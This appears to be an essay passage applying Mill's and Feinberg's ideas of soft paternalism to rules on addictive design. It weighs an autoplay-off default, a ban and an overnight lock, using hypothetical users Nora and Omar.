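John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism but allowed one kind of exception in *On Liberty* (1859). An official who sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him, may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man knows about the danger and wants to cross anyway, the official should let him. Joel Feinberg later called interference like pulling the man back soft paternalism. It protects people from choices that are not really theirs, perhaps because they are ignorant, drugged or confused.

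Supporters of rules on addictive design can similarly argue that the rules restore adults' choices. Nora decided at lunchtime to be asleep by eleven, and autoplay helps keep her awake past then. But she is not much like the man on the bridge, because she knows what will happen and nobody has drugged her. Her midnight choice is weak-willed, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes it less than voluntary. If every weak-willed choice counted as involuntary, the same argument could also justify state control over what adults eat.

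The argument for a default does not depend on settling this, because a default forbids nothing. In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues defended "asymmetric paternalism", rules that greatly help people who make mistakes while burdening everyone else little. Turning autoplay off by default seems to meet that test. Suppose it takes ten seconds to turn autoplay back on. If 100 users all did so, they would lose about 17 minutes in total, once. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add more than 100 minutes a day to the use of about 13 people in every 100. If the default saved each of those 13 one unwanted minute a day, the time saved would exceed the time lost by the end of the second day.

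A ban is much harder to defend by this reasoning, because it would take autoplay away from Omar, who uses it as he means to, and give him nothing in return. This objection is weaker for young children, so the KIDS Act has a reasonable basis for forbidding a feature that the Digital Fairness Act would only let adults turn off.

An off switch or a default does little for Nora if she can turn autoplay back on at midnight. A law could require companies to offer a lock that lets users turn a feature off at once but makes them wait until morning to turn it back on, like the overnight delay in Allcott and colleagues' time limits. Nora would be bound only by her own decision, and Omar would not have to use the lock.
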